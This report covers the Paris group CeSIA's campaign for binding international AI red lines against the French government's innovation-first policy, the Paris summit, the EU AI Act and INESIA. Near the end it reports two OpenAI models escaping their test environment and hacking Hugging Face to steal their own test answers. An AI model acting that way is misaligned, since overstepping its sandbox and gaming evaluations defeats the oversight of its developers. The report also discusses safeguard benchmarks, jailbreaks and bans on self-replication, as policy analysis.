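# CeSIA and the French government's pro-innovation line on AI safety

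## CeSIA, the French government and the February 2025 Paris summit

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a small non-profit in Paris, wants states to agree on binding international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of artificial intelligence. The French government has prioritised investment and adoption, and it prefers to address dangers through testing and voluntary commitments rather than bans. This difference became apparent around the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and co-chaired with India.

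### Frontier AI and the European law

The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas earlier AI systems usually did one job. Models that were at the frontier in February 2025 are well behind it now.

People worry about such models for two different reasons. One is misuse. A model that can explain chemistry or find flaws in software can also help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and it may let a person with little training do what once took a specialist. The other is loss of human control, where a system acting with some autonomy pursues goals its developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop it. Refusing dangerous requests helps against misuse but does little when the system itself is the danger.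 In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh counts both among the concerns that governments recognised at the first AI summit in 2023.

The European Union's AI Act applies in France, so France does not decide these matters alone. The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, and also imposes two separate sets of duties.

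The duties for high-risk uses depend on what a system does, so software that sorts job applicants falls under them even if its model is simple. The Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these duties.

The duties for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, before anyone has decided what to use it for. They are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", in practice, frontier models. Developers of those models must identify serious risks, decide whether the risks are acceptable, reduce them and prepare for incidents. A code of practice sets out how. In its outline of a safety framework under that code, the evaluation group METR lists four risks for developers to address: offensive cyber capability; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The duties have applied since August 2025,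 and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Attachez vos ceintures*, an issue of CeSIA's newsletter, explains that the Commission can demand documents, have a model evaluated and order corrective measures. As a last resort, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

European law therefore already covers the risks that concern CeSIA, though mostly by requiring developers to assess and manage them. The AI Act bans only certain uses of AI. None of these rules apply to companies that stay out of the European market.

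### CeSIA

CeSIA dates from March 2024. Its executive director and co-founder, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had led the AI safety unit of another French group, EffiSciences, since 2022. Alexandre Variengien, also a co-founder, became head of research. In a self-introduction posted on the forum LessWrong shortly before the Paris summit, CeSIA counted eight employees and three freelancers, plus volunteers. A 2026 CV by Segerie gives a team of seven, so the organisation has stayed small while its campaigns have grown. (Its name can mislead an English reader. As CeSIA points out, *sécurité* is the usual French for "safety", and *sûreté* for "security".)

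Teaching came first. Segerie founded ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp in technical AI safety that organisers in other countries have since run more than twenty times. Segerie also teaches a course on the safety of general-purpose AI at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's most selective institutions. CeSIA describes the course as the only accredited one of its kind in the country. The course led to a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*.

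The centre's main technical project before the summit was BELLS, a benchmark for safeguards, which are separate programs that monitor a language model and try to catch attempts to get round its rules. Every safeguard the team tested did badly on at least one set of such attempts, with detection rates below 34.2%. CeSIA drew the political lesson that "evaluations and safeguards are not ready yet". The result covers monitoring programs, not testing in general, but it is a reason to be wary of any policy that relies heavily on technical checks. It also fits CeSIA's usual way of arguing, since its staff say they generally present failures already demonstrated rather than the more theoretical arguments about superhuman AI.

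CeSIA has also worked with the state on policy. It held round tables attended by the French data-protection and cybersecurity authorities and by Mistral AI, the leading French developer. It also advised the government on setting up a national body to evaluate AI, a role now held by INESIA, the institute France created in early 2025. CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting of the EU's code of practice, and Segerie says some of its recommendations went into the final draft word for word. Segerie is now also an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office, in a consortium that deals with harmful manipulation.

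CeSIA's money comes mainly from philanthropy. Its listed funders include Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and an unnamed Swedish foundation. The EU's Erasmus+ programme has paid for some of the bootcamps. The list, which omits smaller donors, includes no AI company or French ministry. That supports CeSIA's description of itself as independent of industry and state, though at least one funder exists specifically to pay for AI safety work.

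### From "safety" to "action"

The British government held the first in the series of AI summits, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It limited the meeting to about 100 people from 30 countries and to the extreme risks of the most advanced models. The summit led to a scientific panel under Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, with advisers nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD. In January 2025 the panel published the International AI Safety Report, a survey of what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI.

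The follow-up in South Korea in May 2024 had already dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the AI Seoul Summit, but it still focused on safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation, and 20 technology organisations have signed the summit's voluntary safety commitments. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, Segerie and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describe both as early steps towards red lines. The resemblance is only partial, because a Seoul threshold lets a developer proceed once it has reduced the risk enough, whereas a red line is an outright ban.

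France had signalled a different attitude before its turn to host. A commission on AI that reported to the government called existential risks from powerful systems hypothetical. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that Paris would have to do more than reject the American and British framing, since both public and expert opinion leaned towards caution. The hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and opened it to a wider group, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli takes "action" to mean adoption and says the larger guest list made consensus much harder to reach but served France's aim of attracting investors.

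### What Paris produced

By that measure the meeting succeeded. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. Most of the attention went to data centres and the nuclear electricity that could run them ("plug, baby, plug"). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion European programme. In a speech at the Grand Palais, Macron described a European model for AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. Caroli notes that he left out safety and fundamental rights, on which the EU had built its approach to AI since 2020.

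The summit's political result was a non-binding text of a few pages, the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population et la planète* (2025). The copy the Élysée released on 11 February lists 60 signatories: 58 states, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. (Caroli counts 61.) Their priorities included narrowing the digital divide, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. They also welcomed a platform for public-interest AI founded by nine countries, and they planned observatories to track AI's effects on energy and jobs.

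One short paragraph deals with safety, where the signatories affirm that trust and safety must advance, acknowledge the role of Bletchley and Seoul, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they promise to keep addressing is to the integrity of information. Weapons and loss of control do not come up, and a footnote limits the whole text to civilian uses.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address "harder questions around national security". The American delegation reportedly disliked the text's multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned Europe against hasty regulation. American pressure seems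 at best a partial explanation for the thinness of the declaration's safety paragraph. Ó hÉigeartaigh relays a report in the *Times* that the Americans had asked for a text without existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations. But the final declaration cites the UN several times and gives AI's energy use a passage of its own, so the hosts were evidently prepared to disregard American requests where they cared to.

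In Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, the organisers also removed frontier risks from the programme rather than just giving them lower priority. Speakers discussed Bengio's report in a back room, companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe much the same scene in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), including the banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". None of the three is neutral, since they all wanted the Bletchley agenda to continue and Campos advises CeSIA. But Caroli also found that safety had almost vanished from the official documents and survived in the side events.

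"Excised" is still a little strong. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, presented several months of work on the security of AI systems under an official strand on trustworthy AI, as it reported the next day in *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). A French Foreign Ministry briefing on the summit also mentions anticipating "the most extreme risks" alongside deepfakes and fraud. French officials knew about the subject and worked on the part that concerns cyberattacks, but they did not include loss of control or biological weapons in the text that heads of state signed.

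Those who had welcomed Bletchley were quickly disappointed. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, had urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The change of tone lasted through the next summit, which India held in New Delhi in February 2026. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* counts fifteen uses of the word "voluntary" in that summit's final statement. Switzerland, the host for 2027, has said it wants to return to governance.

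### CeSIA around the summit

CeSIA had been preparing for Paris since the previous summer. On 29 July 2024 the OECD's AI policy site published *AI Safety Institutes*, in which Variengien and Martinet (2024) surveyed the public bodies that several countries had set up to test advanced models, and argued for solid coordination between them. Martinet is CeSIA's head of policy. Before the summit CeSIA also published an op-ed, supported by Bengio, titled "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed." CeSIA helped to organise a symposium in Paris with Bengio and Russell as keynote speakers, and described the panel's interest in red lines as unanimous.

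The government's partners also heard this argument through an official channel. Before the summit, a group of organisations worked with the French hosts to consult more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, which resulted in The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. CeSIA says the report on the expert consultation cites its contribution eleven times. Segerie and Russell later cited the consultation as one sign of wide support for "clear and enforceable red lines", which the declaration did not include.

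On the morning of 11 February, the day the declaration came out, CeSIA and Sorbonne University held an official side event on the role of AI safety institutes, titled *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks*. The organisers listed the British institute as a participant and, subject to change, INESIA and the EU's AI Office. In the invitation, they described the institutes as uniquely placed to build scientific agreement on the main risks of advanced AI, which governments could then use in making policy. CeSIA and the French state agreed on the value of such institutes, and the state was setting up its own. CeSIA's most visible contribution to the summit concerned evidence and testing, and it called for prohibitions mainly through the op-ed and the consultation.

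That call also had support elsewhere in civil society. After the summit, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) and The Future Society asked 44 organisations to rank ten options for governing AI, and legally binding red lines were among the most strongly supported. The sample was small and drawn from groups already engaged in the debate. The Future Society later launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with CeSIA in September 2025.

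No French minister or summit official appears to have answered CeSIA by name, then or in the following weeks. Despite their public disagreement, CeSIA and French officials have taken part in the same events. Segerie has spoken twice at the French Senate, once in front of the minister for AI, and in 2026 French diplomats took part in a round table that CeSIA co-organised at Sciences Po as part of the preparations for the G7.

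## The French government's case for putting innovation first

The French government's case rests on the premise that a country gains influence over AI by building and using it, and that France and Europe are losing theirs. It does not depend on AI being harmless. The fullest statement of this view is *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), an advisory report by the French Artificial Intelligence Commission. The economist Philippe Aghion chaired the commission with Anne Bouverot, who later organised the Paris summit as Macron's envoy. Its members held hearings with 600 experts and stakeholders and consulted 7,000 people. The government left aside one of the report's boldest proposals, but ministers have since made much the same economic argument.

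### Falling behind

The argument starts with the AI Commission's estimate that the United States invested 20 times as much in AI as France did, or three or four times as much after adjusting for the difference in wealth. Ten of the 100 largest technology companies at the end of 2023 were European. Europe lacked second- and third-tier companies, the size of Adobe or Shopify, as well as giants.

Aghion, Bouverot and their colleagues saw a precedent in digital technology, from which France had gained little. Wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and 14% in France between 2001 and 2022, and they attributed part of the difference to this. The two economies differed in other ways too, so these figures do not show how large that part was. The group calculated that adopting AI quickly would raise France's annual output by €250 billion to €420 billion after ten years, roughly the equivalent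 of a second industrial sector.

That estimate is based on AI automating some work tasks. In one American study the commission cited, customer-service staff who received an AI assistant became 25% more productive. The members acknowledged that such a result holds for one type of job in one company. They also expected the boost to growth to be temporary, ending once every firm has adopted the technology. Growth would stay permanently higher only if AI sped up invention, an effect they called uncertain.

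The case for moving quickly also drew on the history of electricity, which took about twenty years to raise productivity because factories at first kept the layout they had used with water mills. By this argument, owning the technology is not enough, and the countries that reorganise work around it first will take market share from the rest. The commission's plan would have cost the state €5 billion a year for five years. About 45% was for technological and industrial investment and about 1% for governance, though making rules costs less than building chip factories.

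### Depending on other people's models

The AI Commission considered whether France could simply buy American systems. It asked why nobody proposes sovereign multiplication tables, given that the Babylonians were the first to use them, and answered that multiplication tables are the same everywhere but AI models are not. A model reflects the assumptions in its training data, and 93% of the data behind GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was in English. When asked who made the first aeroplane flight, ChatGPT gives the Wright brothers, whereas a French person might name Clément Ader.

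The aeroplane example is harmless, but Bouverot gave a more serious one to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee a few days before the summit (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She said that DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had just startled investors, could give slanted answers to some political questions.

The government's argument also rests on security and trade. A ministry that wants to use AI in defence or energy has to know how the model was trained and where it fails, and it may never learn this from a foreign supplier. France also already had a digital trade deficit of at least €22 billion in 2019. On 18 March 2025, Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told the same committee that Europe could not be content with consuming or regulating AI and had to design it too (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025).

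The AI Commission thought Europe was unlikely to master the whole technology in the medium term, and that waiting for European tools would mean losing the gains. It therefore wanted France to adopt the best systems at once, wherever they came from, and to buy more from Europe as European expertise grew. The first recommendation makes the second harder to follow, because a hospital or ministry that builds its work around an American model now will find it harder to switch later. The commission said more about why France should eventually switch than about what would make it do so.

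### Open models and wide use

The government prefers to catch up through open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers fixed during training, so that anyone can download the model and run or modify it. Openness comes in degrees, since a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data. Meta and Mistral AI had both chosen partial openness when the AI Commission wrote its report.

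Open models have clear public benefits. Outsiders can inspect them, small companies can adapt them without paying to train their own, and governments can run them on their own machines. Bouverot told deputies that France was counting on open source and its talent in the face of American and Chinese advances, and took DeepSeek as evidence that newcomers could compete this way at lower cost. Julien Nocetti, a Foreign Ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, was more wary at the same hearing, pointing out that DeepSeek had not published all its data and that states could exploit open source for political or strategic ends.

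The usual safety objection to open models is that a developer cannot recall them or stop other people from removing their safeguards. The AI Commission found no evidence that open models carried more biological or cyber risk than closed ones. It relied on a RAND Corporation study for the claim that a model was no more useful than a search engine to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70%, but such models were already widely available online, so restricting new ones would not reduce the risk.

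This was a reasonable claim about the models of early 2024. It does not carry over to a model with a dangerous capability that no published model has, because keeping the weights private would still limit access to that capability. The argument has to be made again for each generation of models, with new tests.

The other half of the public-interest case was wide adoption. The commission proposed debates in "AI cafés", training at every age and AI tools for public servants. Bouverot thought practical experience would also calm people, because those who try AI find a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks, not science fiction. Bouverot also thought countries would compete less on models than on what people built with them in fields such as health and industry. That is encouraging for a country without the best model, but it slightly weakens the sovereignty argument, because if applications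 matter most, it matters less who trained the underlying model.

### Rules for uses, not for models

Heavy rules may protect the companies that already lead, most of them American, because start-ups often cannot hire a compliance department as large companies can. The AI Commission made this point fairly cautiously, warning that restrictions on data could leave innovation to the few players able to bear the cost of regulation. It said the AI Act might burden small firms if they had to document everything by hand, but might work well if the checks ran inside the tools developers already use.

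The members worried about excessive or badly designed intervention, but they were not against rules as such. They blamed Europe's earlier failure in digital technology partly on regulating too late, and wanted stronger competition law for AI to keep the market open.

France took a harder position in the negotiations over the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large models that others build applications on. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first. Chappaz later said the principle behind the French position was to regulate the uses of AI according to their risk, not the technology itself. Such a law would set no separate requirements for the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool.

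The principle has two advantages. Legislators can judge the harm a recruitment tool might do much more easily than they can judge a model with many possible uses, and the duties fall on whoever chose the risky application. But a law of this kind works through companies that put a product on the market for a declared purpose. It does little to stop someone from using a model to prepare an attack, or to prevent harm from a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, when it has no declared use. The EU eventually put binding duties on the models as well. Chappaz promised in 2025 to see that France applied the Act in a balanced way that favoured innovation. Whether such rules slow innovation is a separate, empirical question.

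### What the AI Commission made of extreme risks

The AI Commission answered the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" with a no, but called for vigilance. It divided the risks into malicious use, imperfections such as invented facts, and "systemic" risks to society as a whole, which included existential risk. The Commission said that no AI could yet outdo humans at every task, let alone threaten humanity, and that the prospect was "still hypothetical" and might never materialise. It argued that existential risk could not be the "alpha and omega" of French policy.

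People often quote the dismissal without the recommendation that followed it. Because the prospect called for vigilance, the members wanted France to acquire the means to evaluate the most advanced systems and spot new risks early. In a later chapter, they also told readers to prepare for machines that surpass humans in "many, many areas". Much of their calm depended on their expectation that this would happen gradually, giving evaluators time to notice a danger and governments time to react. They called gradual progress likely but gave little argument for it.

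The AI Commission went further on international rules than the government ever did. It proposed a World AI Organization, founded by treaty, with power to set binding standards for AI systems and for how auditors check them. States would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies and other non-state groups would hold the rest. The commission wanted the organisation set up at the summit France was about to host. Bouverot, who co-signed the proposal, then organised that summit, which ended in a non-binding declaration. Binding standards are not prohibitions, but they are closer to what CeSIA wants than anything the summit produced.

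The commission's title also provoked a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"). It is unclear who wrote it, so it cannot be taken as CeSIA's view.

### INESIA

The state did follow the advice on evaluation. INESIA brings together researchers and engineers from four existing bodies: ANSSI; Inria, the national institute for computer science research; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a team of digital specialists who support regulators. The SGDSN, which coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister, steers it jointly with the DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for business. This sharing of control between a security office and an industry office broadly reflects the French approach as a whole.

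INESIA studies how advanced AI behaves, develops ways to test it and helps others apply the regulations. It is not a single national regulator. The AI Commission had opposed creating one, arguing that authorities in each sector needed to build up their own expertise.

ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes a public day that the institute held on its work on 7 December 2026. INESIA's tests cover four areas. In cybersecurity, the researchers measure how far a model can contribute to an attack on an information system. They also measure what sensitive knowledge models share in biology and chemistry, and how models respond to competing narratives in public debate. The fourth area is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The first three areas match risks that METR lists under the EU's code of practice. The remaining risk on METR's list is loss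 of control, which INESIA does not treat as a separate area, although its work on agents may well touch on it.

The same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. It starts from the premise that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematics and carry out complex technical tasks. ANSSI notes that the same abilities could help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly. INESIA's results inform official advice on deploying agents, the detection of foreign information manipulation and the application of the AI Act.

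For 2027, the institute plans better evaluation methods, work on diagnosing incidents, and closer technical cooperation with its counterparts abroad. It also wants "sovereign" skills in adversarial testing, where specialists attack a system to see how it fails. Inria's €13.5 million programme on AI evaluation adds to this effort.

The French line includes safety work on subjects the summit declaration left out. In early 2024 an official commission could treat biological misuse of AI as no worse than a web search, but by late 2026 the state was testing models for it. France also has some national interest in this work. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents INESIA's expertise as a way for France to carry weight in AI safety while it remains far behind the United States and China in building models. But INESIA's job is to measure and advise, so someone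 else has to decide what result would be bad enough to stop a model.

### The Digital Omnibus

The same preference for flexibility led France to support the Digital Omnibus. One part of the package amends the AI Act, and the other amends EU law on data, privacy and cybersecurity.

The AI half postpones the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply in August 2026. According to CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, the proposal would give systems used in sensitive fields such as policing, justice, biometrics and elections until December 2027, and AI in regulated products, such as aircraft and industrial machinery, until August 2028.

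The official reason is that the technical standards were late. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as reliability, and harmonised standards specify what to measure and how to prove compliance. Without them, companies have to guess what compliance means, and a wrong guess hurts small firms most. The AI Commission had already called the 2026 target for the standards ambitious and warned that many markets could stay closed to AI without them.

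Negotiators moved fast on the AI half so that the delay could take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, according to the Sénat's *Omnibus numérique européen*. By June 2026, Renaissance Numérique (2026) was issuing recommendations for implementing the AI half, while still proposing changes to the half on data and privacy.

The omnibus does not postpone the duties for frontier models, so a developer that must assess whether its model could help build a weapon gets no extra time. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) lists the proposal's changes as a delay for high-risk systems, transitional periods for some transparency requirements on generative AI, and amendments on matters such as oversight, documentation and registration. The list does not include the duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force by then. Until the delayed rules apply, the people who lose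 protection are those whom a high-risk system might misjudge, such as a suspect or a job applicant.

France's support follows from positions it already held. Chappaz had warned in March 2025 that the AI Act must not hold back innovation in practice, because Europe needed companies that could defend its vision against rival models. Renaissance Numérique traces Brussels' turn towards simplification to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which started from the same fear of economic decline as the AI Commission.

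CeSIA opposed the package publicly. It objected that, under the proposal, a provider could decide its own system was not high-risk without recording that decision in the EU's public database, so regulators and journalists would have trouble finding out who had opted out. CeSIA also disputed the official reason for the delay. Article 41 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to write provisional "common specifications" when standards are missing, and the Commission had not used this power, which could have avoided the delay. Finally, CeSIA feared that one successful request for relief would encourage others.

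The European Commission replies that simplification will save companies billions of euros and stimulate innovation, but this does not answer the point about Article 41. Supporters could say that provisional specifications would also have taken time to write, and that companies might have had to adapt first to those and then to the final standards. This is a decent argument for a short delay, but it does not justify keeping self-exemptions out of the public register, which would take a company little effort to fill in. Not all French institutions shared the government's view. The subtitle of the Senate's summary calls the omnibus a risk to the protection of citizens' digital rights.

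## CeSIA's case for binding limits and the Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA's objection to letting providers exempt themselves from the rules is part of a wider case for binding limits on AI. It argues that some harms from advanced systems would be irreversible, so the limits have to be in place before those harms occur. Developers assess their own models against thresholds they chose, and competition tempts them to relax those thresholds. CeSIA concludes that states should agree on a list of prohibitions and verify that companies respect them.

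### Why the limits should come first

Fines and lawsuits work after harm has occurred, when the company responsible pays damages and its rivals take more care. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, Segerie and Russell accept that penalties can address some harms, but say they cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. They therefore want developers to prove before release that a system will not cross certain lines. Their argument holds even if disaster is unlikely, as long as there is a real chance of it, but whether there is a real chance of losing control is still disputed.

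The AI Act goes only part of the way towards binding limits. CeSIA points out that a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs a certificate from an independent body before anyone can sell it in Europe, but a frontier model does not. Its developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and then judges whether the model meets it. The European Commission can order an evaluation but does not have to do so before release. On 9 July 2026, CeSIA and six other European organisations wrote to von der Leyen, asking the Commission to enforce the Act diligently. Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the Act through the European Parliament, joined them.

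Companies have also made promises. OpenAI's safety framework commits it to halting development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level, and it can rewrite the framework. A firm that stops alone may also lose customers to a competitor that continues. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open model close to the best American ones, and published no safety evaluation.

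Voluntary limits sometimes hold. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million American defence contract. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their own firms to keep to the same limits, which suggests that much depended on one company's decision. Some developers now want a collective solution. According to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*, Anthropic has called for an option to slow or pause frontier development, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed an international body with the authority to slow it.

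### The comparison with aircraft

CeSIA's favourite example is CS-25, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 1,389-page standard for aeroplanes with a take-off weight above 5,700 kg. Any failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, or less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Cockpit doors must withstand gunfire. The agency checks the manufacturer's evidence, and its own pilots take part in the test flights. CeSIA argues that aviation grew because of such rules. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar comparison at the Security Council in November 2026. He said aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

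The comparison works well on the question of who sets the pass mark, but it is a much less useful guide to how a regulator could check an AI model.

Engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion figure from the known failure rates of parts, rather than by flying for billions of hours. If two independent systems each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail is one in ten billion. Nobody can break a language model down into parts like this, so a developer has to rely on trials of the whole system. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials without a failure.

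Even that would not be enough because, unlike metal fatigue, people who want to misuse a model search for its weakest point. They write "jailbreaks", prompts that get round its safeguards. Segerie and Russell make this point and conclude that statistical error rates are insufficient. Asked whether developers can prove that current language models will stay within a red line, they answer "probably they cannot".

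The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes, which gave investigators wreckage to study and left the rest of the industry intact. CeSIA wants red lines because some AI accidents might leave no chance to learn from them and try again.

Two OpenAI models recently escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to steal the answers to their own tests. CeSIA treats the incident as an early example of what weak rules will lead to. Because it happened during internal evaluation, a certificate required before sale, like the one for an airliner, would have come too late to prevent it. To prevent such incidents, the rules would have to cover development and testing.

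### The Global Call

CeSIA took its argument to the United Nations in September 2025 with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary.

The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines list dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and warn that it will become harder to exert meaningful human control in the coming years. They urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the agreement to build on existing frameworks and company promises, and to hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

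The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched with the signatures of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, according to the organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The people included ten Nobel laureates, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and nine former heads of state or ministers. By mid-2026 the call listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, are among the signatories who work for companies it would restrict. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not, and no government has signed.

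Three days after the launch, Segerie discussed the Call at AI Safety Connect, an event at UN headquarters, with Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute. Iliadis asked whether red lines would "stop innovation". Aguirre replied that unbridled development was not the same as progress, and that diplomacy had already helped prevent the worst outcomes of nuclear technology, according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM. In spring 2026, CeSIA spoke to more than 1,000 participants in a consultation for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states.

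The Call's deadline for working red lines is the end of 2026, but under the campaign's own roadmap, treaty negotiations would only begin by then, through a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers. The earlier steps also went badly. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines in New Delhi in February 2026, and that the Global Dialogue would define a fuller set in Geneva in July. The New Delhi meeting ended with voluntary language. The Geneva meeting drew delegations from 163 countries, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists its recurring themes as unequal access to AI, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation.

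The idea has found support among senior UN officials. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026) and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). But on 24 November, with five weeks left in the year, Guterres was still asking countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, which would not necessarily prohibit anything (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

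### Uses and behaviours

The Call names no red lines. The organisers give examples in an accompanying FAQ and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

A red line on a use bars people from using an AI system for a given purpose, even if the system is capable of it. The organisers' examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring. The organisers would also ban passing off an AI as a human, generating child sexual abuse material, and manipulating whole populations with systems more persuasive than human experts.

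A red line on behaviour forbids an AI system from doing something even when a user tells it to. Surveillance can fall under either kind of red line. A law might forbid a city from tracking pedestrians with AI, while a behavioural rule would stop a home-security agent from tracking the neighbours, even if its owner asked it to. The organisers' examples of behavioural red lines are bans on helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and self-replication without human authorisation. They would also forbid developers from building a system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

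Bans on uses of AI have precedents. The AI Act prohibits social scoring, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Bans on AI behaviours apply to the model itself, so they conflict more directly with the French principle of regulating uses.

Leaving the list open made it easier to gather signatures, but the 300 signatures can't be taken as support for any particular ban. At the launch, eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that the letter called for no concrete next steps. Some of the examples also lack a clear trigger. One would prohibit deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. Read loosely, this might cover models already on sale, since leading companies rated their own newest models in 2025 as a medium to high risk for biological misuse. None of the examples deals with mass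 unemployment, although the Call lists it among the dangers.

The Call is defensible as an opening move, because treaty negotiators often settle definitions late and a technical body could update them as the science changes. The organisers also say that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive hacking, came up independently at each of their workshops in five countries. This is mildly encouraging, but a campaign's own workshops are likely to attract people who already share its concerns.

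### What a ban on self-replication would have to specify

Segerie and Russell suggest that negotiators define a red line by fixing one boundary for clearly acceptable behaviour and another for clearly unacceptable behaviour, then working through cases until the gap between them is small. They think this would be hard for "power-seeking". One possible definition they give is an action that leaves a system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future, but this would also cover renting a faster computer to finish a job.

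Self-replication looks easier to test for because it involves identifiable actions, but the wording of the proposed ban leaves a good deal open. The ban covers systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It follows IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines as a way for countries to coordinate.

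A red line against AI self-replication would first have to define a copy. Developers move models between servers all the time, and an agent may start a second instance of itself to split a task. The dangerous case is presumably a system that transfers its weights to a machine outside its developer's control and keeps running there.

Authorisation is harder to define. If an engineer tells an agent to keep a service online whatever happens, it is unclear whether that authorises the agent to make a backup copy of itself. The rule would have to state who can give permission and whether each copy needs its own.

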